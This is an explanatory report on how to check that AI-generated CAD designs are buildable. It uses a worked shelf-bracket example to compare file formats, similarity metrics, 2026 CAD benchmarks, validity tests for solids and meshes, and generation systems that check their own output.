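# Checking that AI-generated designs can actually be built

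## What AI design tools produce and what "buildable" requires

Generative AI tools turn a sentence, a sketch or a photograph into a design for a physical object, such as a bracket, a pump housing, a bicycle frame or a house. Some return a picture, and others return a file that opens in computer-aided design (CAD) software, which engineers use to draw parts and prepare them for manufacture. Neither kind of output guarantees that the object can be built. A design is buildable if a named process can make its parts, someone can assemble them, and the result does its job within stated limits. Buildability therefore depends on the process and the limits chosen. For example, a 3D printer can make a lattice that no milling cutter could reach into, and a shelf that holds paperbacks may collapse under a heavier load.

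*CADEngBench* (Singh, Dubey and Amador Herrera, 2026) tested eight general-purpose AI models, which wrote 2,400 programs for mechanical parts. Of these, 1,030 produced a usable solid, but only 432 (18% of the total) also met the engineering requirements in the brief. The models had one attempt at each part, and newer ones have since replaced them. *Assessing the CAD Capabilities of General-Purpose AI Models* (Zou, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra much better conditions, with software tools, freedom to check and revise its work, and up to about three hours per part. All 12 of its designs from text met the listed requirements, and 11 were sound solids. But some designs still had faults that the list didn't cover: gaps where parts should have joined, or drive components that nothing held in place.

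The rest of this report uses an invented part as its worked example. An AI tool has generated an aluminium shelf bracket with an arm 100 mm long, 20 mm wide and 5 mm thick. The arm has two 5 mm screw holes and must carry 500 N, roughly the weight of 50 kg, at its free end. It slots into a 40 mm mounting block that has a pocket 30 mm deep. On screen it looks like any other shelf bracket. Like most briefs, this one leaves out important details, including the alloy, the manufacturing process, the size of the pocket's opening and which way up the arm sits. The arm's orientation matters because the same load causes four times as much bending stress when the arm lies flat as when it stands on edge.

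### From loads to examples

Software proposed shapes for parts long before the current AI models existed. Topology optimisation, which dates from the late 1980s, starts with a block of material, the points that hold it in place and the loads that act on it. An algorithm then redistributes the material step by step, thinning regions that carry little force, until the part is as stiff as it can be for a given weight. Software companies later sold this and related methods as "generative design". The results often look like bone, and some are awkward to make, but the method accounts for the loads from the start.

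A learned generator starts from examples instead. Training adjusts it until its output resembles a collection of existing designs, and it then produces new designs of the same kind. *Deep Generative Design* (2019) was an early attempt to combine learning with optimisation. It proposed training a generator on topology-optimised shapes, partly because companies keep their own designs confidential and partly because a generative model alone could not guarantee engineering feasibility.

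Wu, Xiao and Zheng (2021) built *DeepCAD*, which they describe as the first generator of CAD operations rather than finished surfaces. They represented each part as a sequence of operations, much like words in a sentence, in which flat sketches are drawn and then extruded into solids. They trained a Transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, on 178,238 of these sequences from the public repository of the CAD company Onshape. To keep the set of operations small, they excluded every design that used anything other than sketches and extrusions, so the system had no operation for rounding an edge.

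Other researchers generate the finished solid directly. *Autoregressive B-Rep Shape Generation with Parametric Surfaces* (2026) gives two reasons: operation sequences limit a generator to a few commands, and there are far fewer recorded sequences than recorded solids.

Then general language models became good enough at programming to write CAD scripts themselves. *IndustryForge-27B* (2026), which presents a model for industrial CAD, dates this shift to the preceding two years. It also reports that general models do much worse at designing parts that a factory can make and assemble than at writing programs that run. There are now many such generators, and *CADBench* (2026) compares eleven of them on 18,000 samples. Commercial products work the same way. In AdamCAD, for example, a language model writes a script and a separate program draws the part from it. The CAD journalist Grabowski, in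 *AI is my CAD Co-Pilot*, asked AdamCAD for a lock washer, a split ring that AI systems often get wrong. Of the four language models it offered, only Gemini 3.1 Pro got the washer right. Two others were faster but got it wrong, and Grabowski gave up on the fourth after an hour. This was one small request on models that are no longer the newest, so it is weak evidence about which to buy, but it does show that a quick answer can't be assumed to be correct.

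### What each kind of file leaves out

How much anyone can check depends first on the form in which the design arrives.

Of the outputs AI design tools produce, an image contains the least information. A rendering of the bracket shows one side of it, so the back, the depth of the holes and the inside of the pocket have to be guessed. More views help with the hidden sides, but Zou and colleagues point out that images without a dimensional reference cannot fix the absolute scale. They gave GPT-6 Astra seven views of each of six parts and asked for a solid. In one case the outlines agreed almost perfectly, but the greatest distance between the two surfaces was 64 mm. The outlines' intersection over union (IoU), the area that two shapes share divided by the area they cover together, was 0.99, where 1 means identical. Wrong scale presumably explains much of the 64 mm, because the same bracket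 outline fits a 100 mm arm and a 150 mm arm equally well.

A mesh is a surface made of many small flat triangles. AI tools for games and visual effects usually produce meshes, and 3D printers accept them too, most often as STL files. The Library of Congress's *STL (STereoLithography) File Format Family* traces the format to 1988 and describes it as storing three corner points and the outward-facing direction for each triangle. It stores little else, so the bracket's 5 mm screw hole becomes a ring of narrow flat strips, with no record that the ring is a hole or that its diameter is 5 mm. Changing the hole to 6 mm means moving the triangles. Smooth curves can take thousands of triangles, and exports from CAD software often contain gaps. The file also doesn't specify the part's size, since according to *The StL Format* its coordinates are in arbitrary units, so an arm 100 units long could be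 100 mm or 100 inches.

Engineers mostly exchange a boundary representation, or B-rep, which describes a solid by its exact faces, edges and corners and how they connect. In a B-rep, the screw hole is a true cylinder with a radius of 2.5 mm. Programs usually exchange B-reps as STEP files, a plain-text standard first published in 1994 (Library of Congress, *STEP-file, ISO 10303-21*). A STEP file can also hold tolerances, which state how far each dimension may stray from its stated value. *A portrait of an ISO STEP tolerancing standard* (Barnard, Frechette and Srinivasan, 2014) describes how the version called AP242 does this. *STEP for Geometric Dimensioning and Tolerancing*, by the software firm STEP Tools, calls tolerances the most important addition to the bare geometry because they drive the choice of process and tools. But the standard only provides a place to record tolerances, so if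 a generator outputs only geometry, the file contains none and the machinist has to ask for them.

A B-rep doesn't record the steps that produced the shape. Wu and colleagues note that software easily converts a sequence of operations into a B-rep, while the reverse is hard because different sequences can produce the same solid. A CAD program keeps the steps. It is code, for example in the Python library CadQuery, that builds the solid step by step when it runs. The bracket's thickness can be a named number near the top of the program, so changing it from 5 to 8 and running the program again should give a thicker bracket. Such edits can fail. When Zou and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra rebuild existing parts in editable form, making the housing deeper in one of them closed up its holes, because nothing in the model tied the holes to the depth.

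*Text-To-CAD Is Getting More Real, But It's Not There Yet* (Fabbaloo, 2026) identifies what is missing as intent, meaning which dimensions matter, which features depend on which, and how the part fits together with others. A good CAD program captures some of this, but none of the four forms, as generators normally produce them, records that the bracket must hold 500 N.

### Why plausible designs fail

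The cause lies mostly in what a generator learns from. *Beyond Statistical Similarity* (Regenwetter, Srivastava and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model trained on centrifugal pumps. The training usefully steers the model towards designs that look like centrifugal pumps, but not towards pumps that work. The paper also compares two bicycle frames that most measures of distance would rate as the closest match in a data set of thousands. One has a joint where the tubes do not quite connect, and under the same load the deflections of the two frames differ by a factor of more than a hundred. A generator that reproduces the sound frame to within a millimetre can therefore still produce the faulty one.

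The DeepCAD data set makes this worse. It describes each operation with sixteen numbers, such as coordinates, angles, a radius and extrusion distances, but none specifies a material, load, tolerance or manufacturing process. Wu and colleagues also scaled every part to fit the same cube, so a small shelf and a large girder with the same proportions become identical, and they rounded dimensions to 256 levels. If the bracket's arm spans that cube, its thickness can change only in steps of about 0.4 mm, which is more than the clearance it needs to slide into its pocket.

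It is not clear that more data of the same kind would help, and such data is scarce. *Deep Generative Models in Engineering Design* (2021) lists missing, small and skewed data sets among the field's greatest obstacles, and *IndustryForge-27B* adds that public CAD data consists overwhelmingly of single parts, with little on how parts fit together. One response is to generate examples, as *Zero-to-CAD* (2026) does by using AI agents to write on the order of a million CAD programs without real designs. In *Shaping Realities* (2024), Faruqi, Tian and colleagues also point out that mesh generators are trained to maximise apparent visual quality, and that restyling the outside of a medical thumb splint can weaken it even when the surface touching the skin stays the same.

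Researchers have followed the same habit in scoring CAD generators. *Physics-in-the-Loop* (2026) observes that they have relied mainly on similarity measures, which rate how close an output comes to a reference shape or to the training data. A generator can score well on these measures and still produce the second bicycle frame.

This argument is strongest for generators trained only on shapes. A general language model is also trained on text about beams, screw threads and aluminium alloys, and Zou and colleagues saw GPT-6 Astra choose dimensions from a description of what a part must do and run engineering calculations on the result. Such models therefore have at least some of the relevant knowledge, but they apply it unreliably, and a bracket sized by calculation looks much like one that merely resembles other brackets.

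### Five questions, cheapest first

"Does it work?" bundles together several questions that need different evidence. For the bracket they are these:

1. Is the geometry valid? A valid solid is a closed shape that does not cut through itself and is manifold, which in practice means that every edge joins exactly two faces. Inside and outside are then defined everywhere.
2. Can a process make it? This is manufacturability: whether a given process and machine can produce the part at the required accuracy. Each process comes with design rules, numerical limits such as a minimum wall thickness. Singh and colleagues used a generic set, with walls of at least 1 mm, holes of at least 2 mm and no hole deeper than eight times its diameter. The arm's screw holes pass easily.
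3. Do the parts fit? The arm needs some clearance, a gap between it and the walls of the pocket. If both measure exactly 5 mm on screen, the tolerances decide whether the real arm goes in.
4. Does it carry its loads? The usual tool is finite element analysis (FEA), a simulation that divides the part into small elements and computes stress and movement under load. The stress at which the aluminium yields, divided by the highest stress in the part, gives the safety factor. Where FEA is too slow, a surrogate model, a fast learned approximation of the simulation, can stand in for it.
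5. Has anyone built it, loaded it and measured what happened?

Passing one of these checks is weak evidence that a design will pass the next. *MUSE* (2026), a benchmark for designs with several components, warns that a correct assembly structure with matching interfaces does not show that a design can carry its load, uses a suitable material or is safe to use. A model that does well on one kind of check also may not do well on another. Singh and colleagues ranked eight models on building parts that respond correctly to changed dimensions, and again on predicting how two parts join and move. The two rankings were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.05). Eight models is a small sample, but the result is a reason for buyers not to infer one ability from the other.

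The questions are ordered by the resources needed to answer them, from least to most. Software can usually answer the first in seconds from the file alone. The second needs someone to name a process and a machine, and the third needs the mating part. The fourth needs a material, loads, supports and a person who knows how to set up the simulation, which Faruqi and colleagues describe as a real barrier for non-experts. Answering the fifth uses up metal and machine time.

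Later checks also depend on earlier ones, since a simulation may not run if the solid has a hole in its surface. Singh and colleagues planned simulations for 164 parts, but only 16% to 54% of the generated versions, depending on the model, got far enough to be compared with the reference.

For the first four questions, a deterministic check is preferable wherever one exists. Such a check is computed from the geometry or physics and gives the same answer every time. The common alternative is a vision-language judge, an AI model that scores a design from rendered pictures or drawings. It can comment on things that nobody has written a test for, but it relies on the same appearance that made the design plausible.

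This sequence is only a default. It can make sense to estimate the bracket's strength first, because a one-line beam formula takes about a minute and there is no point in refining the geometry if the bracket is far too weak. The checks also have to start again from the first question whenever the design changes. If a simulation shows that the arm is too weak and someone thickens it from 5 mm to 8 mm, the new arm no longer fits a pocket sized for the old one, and the program that rebuilt it may have damaged a screw hole.

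## Choosing a score that does not reward looks alone

Few people who need a bracket will test AI design tools themselves. Most will choose one from a leaderboard or a launch announcement, so the score reported there acts as a first check on every design the tool later produces. Most of these scores measure similarity. They are quick to compute, but an unusable part can still score very well.

### Scores computed from the shape

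Intersection over union works for solids much as it does for outlines. For a generated solid $A$ and a reference solid $B$,

$$\mathrm{IoU}(A,B)=\frac{\text{volume}(A\cap B)}{\text{volume}(A\cup B)}$$

Software usually divides space into small cubes, called voxels, and counts how many lie inside both shapes and how many lie inside at least one. The bracket's arm measures 100 × 20 × 5 mm, which is 10,000 mm³ before drilling. Each 5 mm screw hole removes π × 2.5² × 5, or about 98 mm³. If a generator leaves out both holes, nobody can attach the shelf, but the two solids still share 9,804 mm³ of a combined 10,000 mm³, and the IoU is 0.98.

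Chamfer distance compares surfaces instead of volumes. Software scatters points $P$ over one surface and $Q$ over the other, finds the nearest neighbour of each point on the opposite surface, and averages the distances:

$$\mathrm{CD}(P,Q)=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\min_{q\in Q}\lVert p-q\rVert+\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\min_{p\in P}\lVert q-p\rVert$$

Chamfer distances from different papers are hard to compare. Some researchers square the distances between points, which changes the results. *CADBench* reports that papers also differ in how many points they sample and how they align the two shapes before measuring.

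*CADBench* adds a surface IoU, the share of points on each surface that lie close to the other, averaged over the two surfaces. A point counts as close if it is within 1% of the diagonal of the reference's bounding box, which is about 1 mm for the arm. A stricter alternative is the Hausdorff distance, which takes the largest nearest-neighbour distance instead of the average.

The table compares five versions of the arm with the correct one, at true size and laid centre on centre.

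| Version of the arm | IoU | Chamfer distance | Surface IoU | Largest distance | In use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No screw holes | 0.98 | 0.05 mm | 0.99 | 2.5 mm | Nobody can fix the shelf |
| 0.1 mm too thick | 0.98 | 0.07 mm | 1.00 | 0.05 mm | Works, perhaps after sanding |
| Holes 10 mm out of place | 0.96 | 0.10 mm | 0.98 | 2.5 mm | Screws don't line up |
| 4 mm thick | 0.80 | 0.78 mm | 1.00 | 0.5 mm | 56% more bending stress if the arm lies flat |
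| 8 mm thick | 0.63 | 2.1 mm | 0.34 | 1.5 mm | 61% less bending stress if flat, but needs a bigger pocket |

IoU doesn't distinguish the arm with no holes, which is useless, from the arm that needs a little sanding, and Chamfer distance ranks the useless arm higher. Surface IoU gives a perfect score to an arm that is a fifth too thin. The strongest of the five arms ranks last on three of the four measures because they all measure distance from one particular design, so an arm can score worse for differing from that design even when the difference is an improvement.

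Drilling holes in the wrong place can also give a lower IoU than not drilling them. For a 5 mm hole, this happens when the position is off by more than about 2 mm. If a generator usually misplaces holes by more than that, training it to raise IoU should push it towards leaving them out.

The missing holes do show up in the largest distance, which is 2.5 mm. In Zou and colleagues' tests, this measure also revealed the 64 mm error that a silhouette overlap of 0.99 had hidden. But a single stray point on an otherwise perfect part ruins the score, which may be why averages are more popular.

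A summary score over many parts can also hide failures. *CADBench* reports the median IoU and counts failed programs as zero, so the median could be 0.95 even if almost half the programs failed. It calculates the median Chamfer distance over successful programs only, so a model whose programs fail on the difficult parts is scored only on the easier ones. Anyone quoting the Chamfer figures should also quote the share of programs that produce a valid shape, which *CADBench* publishes.

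### Scores computed from pictures

The best-known picture score is the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, which researchers developed for image generators. A neural network called Inception, which learned to classify photographs, turns each image into a list of numbers. The method then treats the lists from the real images as one bell-shaped cloud and those from the generated images as another, and measures how far apart the clouds are:

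$$\mathrm{FID}=\lVert\mu_r-\mu_g\rVert^2+\mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

Here $\mu$ is the centre of each cloud and $\Sigma$ describes its spread, with the subscripts $r$ for real and $g$ for generated. A score of zero means that the clouds coincide.

Regenwetter and colleagues doubt that this carries over to engineering. The network learned from photographs of things such as animals and food, and the features it learned may not hold any useful information about structures. FID also scores a whole set of designs. It can rank two generators that each made a thousand brackets, but it cannot score the single bracket that someone needs for a shelf.

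Vision-language judges do score single designs, but there is no standard formula. The evaluator renders the part from a few angles, sends the pictures to a model with the brief and a marking guide, and averages its marks. How well this works depends on what the marks are compared with. *ExpConCAD* (2026), which presents a system for generating CAD from text, reports a Spearman correlation of 0.84 between a judge given two views and human ratings of whether a shape matched its description. (Spearman correlation compares rankings, with 1 meaning perfect agreement and 0 meaning none.) A judge given the more usual three views matched human ratings less closely, so the choice of camera angle alone affects the score.

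*neuralCAD-Edit* (2026), a benchmark for changing existing CAD models, found much weaker agreement between its AI judge and CAD experts. The judge was GPT 5.2, which newer models have since replaced. The automatic measure that agreed best with the experts compared image features from DINOv2, a general-purpose vision network, but even that sometimes passed a poor edit because it looked like the right one. McCarthy and Perrett (2026), of Autodesk Research, describe what appears to be the same project. They conclude that geometric measures and AI judges gave a rough sense of how good a model was but did not correlate strongly with expert ratings.

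These results are largely compatible. The raters for *ExpConCAD* judged whether a shape fitted a description, using the same three criteria as the judge's prompt. A model can plausibly do that from pictures. The experts in *neuralCAD-Edit* assessed whether an edit was good CAD work, which depends on more than appearance.

Human votes on renders have the same limitation. The simplest version shows people two designs and reports how often each generator wins. Leaderboards often go a step further and fit a strength $s$ to each generator so that

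$$P(i\text{ beats }j)=\frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_i}+e^{s_j}}$$

Scoring generators by head-to-head votes puts many of them on one scale, even if some were never compared directly. But the score reflects only what the voters could see, and from the front a screw hole that goes right through the arm looks much like a dimple 1 mm deep. Regenwetter and colleagues note that untrained voters may miss that a design is infeasible. They describe expert review as the gold standard, but slow and expensive.

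### The 2023 critique and what became of it

Regenwetter and colleagues made the general case against relying on similarity in 2023, when most generators for engineering design had been trained only for similarity. They sort measures into five groups. Similarity covers whether outputs resemble the data and span its full range. Design exploration covers how new the designs are and how much they vary. Constraint satisfaction covers whether a design obeys hard rules, for example that the bracket's arm fits its pocket. Design quality covers how well a design performs, such as how far the arm bends under 500 N, and whether it meets stated targets. Conditioning covers whether the generator follows instructions, for example by producing a 100 mm arm when asked for one.

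They tested the measures on a dataset of roughly 4,000 valid bicycle frames, each described by 37 parameters and labelled with ten structural values such as weight, safety factors and deflections. They trained three generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network produces designs and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones. The plain version was trained only to imitate the frames. The second, MO-PaDGAN, was also rewarded for performance and variety. The third, DTAI-GAN, added ten performance targets and a classifier that steered it away from invalid frames.

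The plain GAN matched the existing frames best but came last on every measure of performance. DTAI-GAN came first on performance and was significantly better at satisfying the constraints. It also produced many frames far from the centre of the data. It met targets only slightly more often than MO-PaDGAN, but when it missed, it missed by less.

The same paper illustrates the size of the trade-off with a simpler two-dimensional problem, in which the plain GAN's designs met a weighted 16% of their performance targets and MO-PaDGAN's met 43%. The plain GAN would still have led on almost every similarity measure. Hypervolume, a combined measure of how good the best designs were, rose from 0.460 to 0.571 with MO-PaDGAN. One of the six figures got worse: the average distance from the best known designs grew from 0.215 to 0.315. The paper's text counts this in MO-PaDGAN's favor, although by the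 paper's own definition a larger distance is worse.

These were small networks working on short lists of numbers, very different from a language model that writes CAD programs. But the result about scores doesn't depend on the type of network. Anyone who had chosen among the three bicycle generators by similarity would have picked the one with the weakest frames.

Researchers have since partly adopted the critique. *CADEngBench* scores parts with engineering checks and simulation. *CAD-bench*, from 2026, sets 17 tasks, from basic solids to threaded pairs and working gear trains, on the grounds that appearance and coarse similarity miss exact dimensions, mating surfaces and function. Other benchmarks still rely mainly on similarity. Ahmed, who co-wrote the 2023 critique, also co-wrote *CADBench*, whose six measures are three kinds of similarity, the share of valid shapes and two counts of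 program length. *CADBench* uses variety to choose its test parts but does not score the variety of the outputs.

*CAD-from-Code* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers the most direct remedy for the missing holes. The system generates test parts together with their answers. For each reference part, it also produces "keep-in" regions, where there must be material, and "keep-out" regions, where there must be none. For the bracket, the keep-out regions would be 5 mm cylinders, one through each screw hole. An arm without holes fills both cylinders, so it fails whatever its overall IoU. The check is deterministic and needs no AI judge, but somebody has to decide in advance which regions matter. Six AI agents scored between 0.293 and 0.727 on the resulting benchmark of 85 tasks.

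### What the 2026 benchmarks measure

BenchCAD, CADBench, CAD-bench, CADGenBench and Parametric CAD Bench are five different benchmarks with similar names, all cited in *Parametric CAD Bench v3* (2026). Parametric CAD Bench first appeared in May, and its second version, in September, was announced as a correction. A claim that a model "gets 90% on the CAD benchmark" therefore means very little without the benchmark's exact name, the version and the task.

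*CADBench* gives a model pictures or a mesh of an existing object and measures how well the program it writes reproduces that object. Specialised models given a clean mesh did far better than general-purpose models given images, but some of the specialised models did much worse when the style of the input changed. The ranking also depended on which of the six measures was used, so a vendor has a fair chance of finding one that makes its model look good.

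*BenchCAD* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is a broader benchmark, with 17,900 CadQuery programs in 106 families of industrial parts, about half of which take their dimensions from published standards. It has four tasks: writing a program from four views of a part, editing a program as instructed, answering questions about pictures, and answering questions about code. The main score for writing programs is IoU, with a separate measure of whether the model used the operations the part needs.

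The results from May show fairly clearly that a model can get a part's outline right and still get the part wrong. A hexagonal bolt came out with roughly the right body but no thread. A twisted bracket became two flat plates at right angles, without the twist that should join them. A web post about the project, also called *BenchCAD* (2026), summarizes the pattern as "The cartoon is right; the part isn't." On questions about parts, the best model scored about 0.838 from code and 0.587 from pictures, and the picture score is less impressive than it sounds because a test with blank pictures scored 0.375.

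For edits, Zhang and colleagues found a neat way round the insensitivity of IoU. They measure how much of the distance from the original part $O$ to the target $T$ the generated part $G$ has covered:

$$\text{score}=\frac{\mathrm{IoU}(G,T)-\mathrm{IoU}(O,T)}{1-\mathrm{IoU}(O,T)}$$

Negative edit scores count as zero. Suppose the bracket's arm starts without holes and the instruction is to drill them. A model that returns the arm unchanged has an IoU of 0.98 with the target but an edit score of 0. GPT-5.3, the best model in May, averaged 0.865 on this stricter scale, so a current model can still score well on it. The edit score requires a known starting point, which a design made from scratch doesn't have.

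Scores have risen quickly since. Fabbaloo reported in September that BenchCAD was close to saturation, where the best models score too high for the test to separate them. The software company Vellum reproduces OpenAI's figures: 95.9% for GPT-6 Astra, 84.3% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 83.3% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In May the best general-purpose model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had a combined score of 0.318 for writing programs from pictures. The two sets of figures may cover different mixes of tasks, so the size of the improvement is uncertain, but it is clearly large.

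Familiarity with the test parts could account for some of GPT-6 Astra's headline score. The benchmark's parts have been public since May, and Zhang and colleagues showed how much familiarity can matter by training a small model on them. The model scored 0.46 on ten part families withheld from its training, while a version trained on those families scored 0.82. Every program the first version wrote for the unfamiliar parts ran without error, but contained only about a third of the essential operations. This does not show that GPT-6 Astra trained on the test parts, but a buyer with unusual parts should expect a lower score than the headline figure.

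BenchCAD 2.0 is harder. In July, BenchCAD's own page described it as a test of agents on designs drawn from a community of users, in which a model can use tools, see the results of running its program and revise its work over several rounds. OpenAI reported 0.594 for GPT-6 Astra, which had come close to full marks on the first version, and 0.875 for a newer internal model. The second version may soon be too easy as well.

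CADGenBench, a website and leaderboard with code hosted by the AI company Hugging Face, publishes separate documents on submission requirements and validation. On any benchmark, such documents are worth reading before the ranking because they describe what a submission has to pass before similarity is considered.

A score of 0.875 measures similarity, not the share of parts that can be built. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this limit of the first version of BenchCAD. A gear in their data may take its dimensions from an international standard, but nobody has checked it against the tolerances or materials that the standard requires. Their scoring can also ignore rotation and scale, which is fair to a model that sees only pictures but means that a bracket at half size could receive full marks. The other similarity scores don't measure buildability either. They don't account for the manufacturing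 process, mating parts or loads, so they don't cover four of the five questions about the bracket.

### Where similarity is the right measure

There is still a good case for keeping these scores. They need so little computing that they can be run at a scale no other check could match. *CADBench* scored more than 1.4 million generated programs, far too many to simulate, let alone have engineers review. IoU also gives the same score every time, unlike an AI judge, and two research groups that use the same reference parts and alignment can compare their results directly. Regenwetter and colleagues themselves advise against giving up similarity.

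The case for scoring by similarity is strongest when the reference is a part that somebody has made and used. Suppose one of two identical shelf brackets has snapped, and an AI tool has to turn a scan of the intact one into a CAD file. The original was buildable and strong enough, so a sufficiently exact copy in the same material is too, and the score needs to measure little besides similarity.

"Sufficiently exact" has to mean that the largest distance between the surfaces, measured at true size, is within the part's tolerance. The missing holes show why an average is not enough. If some surfaces matter more than others, such as the sides of the arm that slide into the pocket, each surface needs its own limit.

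Most people who use a text-to-CAD tool have no such reference. They have a sentence describing what they need, and many different brackets would satisfy it. *CADBench* leaves out text prompts because a description often doesn't specify one correct shape. For those users, benchmark scores are a reasonable way to shortlist tools, in line with McCarthy and Perrett's finding that automatic measures give a rough sense of a model's ability, but a poor way to decide whether to accept a particular bracket.

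Even the strict version of similarity can pass the faulty bicycle frame. If the gap in the frame is narrower than the tolerance, every point on its surface can lie within the tolerance of the sound frame's surface. The distance between two surfaces doesn't show whether two pieces of metal are joined, so checking that requires a test of the solid itself.

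## Checking that the file describes a valid, editable solid

The simplest test for the faulty bicycle frame, whose tubes stop just short of each other, is to count the solids in the file. A frame should be one solid, and so should the bracket's arm. If the gap runs all the way round a joint, the file contains two solids, which CAD software can count quickly without a reference shape.

Li and colleagues count the solids in every part their system generates, but this step is easy to leave out. The first gate that Singh and colleagues apply requires the program to run, create at least one valid solid, export it as a STEP file and load that file back in. A frame in two pieces could pass because each piece is a valid solid. The reloading step is still worth copying because a manufacturer will usually receive the STEP file, not the program.

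### Six tests, in order

A CAD program can fail before it produces any shape. Suppose the code for the arm rounds the top and bottom edges of its 5 mm side with a radius of 3 mm. The two curves together need 6 mm, so the geometry kernel, the library that does the solid modelling, will normally stop with an error. This failure is easy to handle because the error message usually points to the line at fault. A program can also finish normally and return an empty shape, so it's worth checking that the volume is above zero.

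The surface also has to be closed, or watertight. For a mesh, software counts the triangles that use each edge. An edge with only one triangle borders an opening, which may be a missing face or a crack too fine to see on screen. Either way, the shape has no definite inside, so 3D-printing software can't reliably determine what to fill. B-reps can fail in the same way. GPT-6 Astra built one engine part for Zou and colleagues that consisted of two surfaces and no solid, and a lathe chuck that included 371 faces belonging to no solid.

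Euler's formula gives a quick check on a whole mesh. For a closed surface in one piece with no holes through it, the numbers of corners $V$, edges $E$ and triangles $F$ satisfy

$$V-E+F=2$$

A cube has 8 corners. Splitting each of its 6 square faces into 2 triangles gives 12 triangles and adds 6 diagonals to the 12 original edges, making 18 edges. Corners minus edges plus triangles is then 8 − 18 + 12 = 2. If one triangle is missing but its corners and edges remain, the result is 8 − 18 + 11 = 1.

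Each hole through a part lowers the expected total by 2. The arm has two screw holes, so a correct mesh of it gives −2, and anyone who insisted on 2 would reject the good arm and accept the one with no holes. Nor does the right total prove that a mesh is closed. Two separate cubes that each lack a triangle give 16 − 36 + 22 = 2. Counting triangles at each edge is therefore the real test of closure, and the Euler total is more useful as a cheap count of through holes. (The faces of a B-rep can have holes of their own, which this formula doesn't allow for, so a STEP file needs converting to triangles first.)

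The third test is that no edge has more than two faces. If two blocks touch only along one edge, four faces meet there, and the joint has no width, so no process can make it. In Astra's model of a radial engine, one edge of a connecting rod appeared four times in the face boundaries. The same pass through the file can check that all faces point outwards. On a connection pin in one of Astra's walking robots, some did not.

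A surface can meet all these conditions and still pass through itself, like a sleeve pushed through its own side. Counting edges doesn't reveal this, so software has to compare the faces, which takes longer. On the bracket, the fault could come from placing a 5 mm screw hole with its centre exactly 2.5 mm from the arm's long side. The wall of the hole would then touch the side along a line, where the metal would have zero thickness. Three motor supports in another of Astra's robots failed for this reason. Moving the hole inwards by 0.1 mm would make the solid valid, but the wall would be only 0.1 mm thick, which is a problem for machining.

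A valid solid can still be the wrong size, so scale needs its own test. The housing behind the 64 mm error mentioned earlier was valid but about 3.9 times too large, at 107 × 104 × 60 mm instead of roughly 27 × 26 × 15 mm. The original measures 1.07 × 1.04 × 0.60 inches, so the copy had the right digits in the wrong unit. That is probably a coincidence, since Astra made the same housing 64 mm and 75 mm long when it had fewer views. Comparing the part's overall dimensions with the brief reveals scale errors. If the arm comes out 2,540 mm long, for example, some program has read millimetres as inches.

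Finally, the shape has to be meshable, meaning that simulation software can divide it into small elements. The usual obstacles are very short edges and sliver-like faces, which make the software stop or produce badly distorted elements. Some of Astra's models look likely to be hard to mesh because Astra built their curved surfaces from stacks of thin, flat-sided slices. Its copy of a gearbox had 55,640 faces, compared with 10,391 in the original.

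### What automatic repair can change

Mesh editors and 3D-printing programs often offer to fix these faults automatically. The repaired file usually passes the tests, but it may describe a different part.

Suppose a mesh of the arm has lost the cylindrical wall of one screw hole, leaving a round opening in the top and another in the bottom. A typical hole-filling tool covers each opening with a flat patch instead of rebuilding the wall, as the designer would want, so the screw hole disappears. The arm is now closed, every edge joins two triangles and no face cuts another. Its volume is only about 1% (98 mm³) too high, but its Euler total is 0 instead of −2.

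Other repairs have different side effects. Merging corners that lie within 0.2 mm of each other closes small cracks, but it can weld the arm to a pocket wall 0.1 mm away. Deleting small loose pieces may remove a screw. Rebuilding the whole surface from voxels closes almost any hole, but it rounds sharp edges and fills narrow gaps.

A repaired file needs to be checked against the intended part for overall dimensions, volume, number of pieces and Euler total. If the part came from a CAD program, it's better to correct the program and run it again than to repair the file, because otherwise the fault returns the next time somebody changes a dimension.

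### Running the tests during generation

A generator can run some of these tests itself and use the results to revise the part. *CADSmith* (Barkley, Loghmani and Barati Farimani, 2026) describes a system that does this. One AI agent turns the request into a plan with explicit dimensions, and another writes a CadQuery program using the library's documentation. If the program crashes, an agent tries up to three times to fix it. If it runs, the geometry kernel measures the part's volume and overall dimensions, counts its faces, edges and corners, and tests whether it is a valid solid.

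A vision-language judge then compares the request, the code, the measurements and three rendered views. The judge is a stronger model than the one that wrote the code, to reduce the risk of a model approving its own mistakes. It can send the part back up to five times, but a solid that the kernel reports as invalid fails even if the judge approves it.

Barkley and colleagues wrote 100 requests by hand, along with a reference program for each. Half the requests were for basic shapes, a quarter for ordinary engineering parts and a quarter for more complex designs. They compared the full system with a version whose judge saw no pictures, and with a single call to the code-writing model. The Chamfer distances here are in squared millimetres.

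| Set-up | Programs that ran | Median Chamfer distance | Mean Chamfer distance | Median IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single request | 95% | 0.55 | 28.37 | 0.81 |
| Checks, no pictures | 99% | 0.48 | 18.19 | 0.96 |
| Full system | 100% | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.96 |

The median distance barely changed while the mean fell by 97%, so most of that improvement came from a few parts that had been badly wrong. Pictures mattered most for the complex parts, where removing them raised the mean distance from 1.42 to 49.68. A part can have a plausible volume and the right overall dimensions and still be the wrong shape. That is a fair reason to use a vision-language judge alongside measurements, though not in place of them.

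It's less clear how much the correction loop contributed. The system accepted 88 of the 100 parts without any geometric revision, so much of the improvement may have come from the planning and the documentation, which the single-request version lacked. The experiment doesn't separate their effects from the loop's.

In a failure much like the bicycle frame, the system accepted a quadcopter frame at the first attempt, with an IoU of 0.985, although there were small gaps between the arms and the central hub. The judge missed the gaps in the three views. Barkley and colleagues don't list the number of solids among their kernel measurements. That count would have revealed the fault if the gaps completely separated the arms from the hub.

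*Foundation Models for Automatic CAD Generation* (de Curtò, Guillén and de Zarzà, 2026) presents LLMForge, a system that gives the AI model much less to do. The model fills in a form with the type of part (plate, box, cylinder or L-bracket), its dimensions and its holes. Ordinary code then builds a mesh from the form. The model can revise its first attempt up to three times, and the system keeps the version with the best score. In one set-up the feedback comes from calculations on the form and on rendered images, and in the other a vision-language model adds comments.

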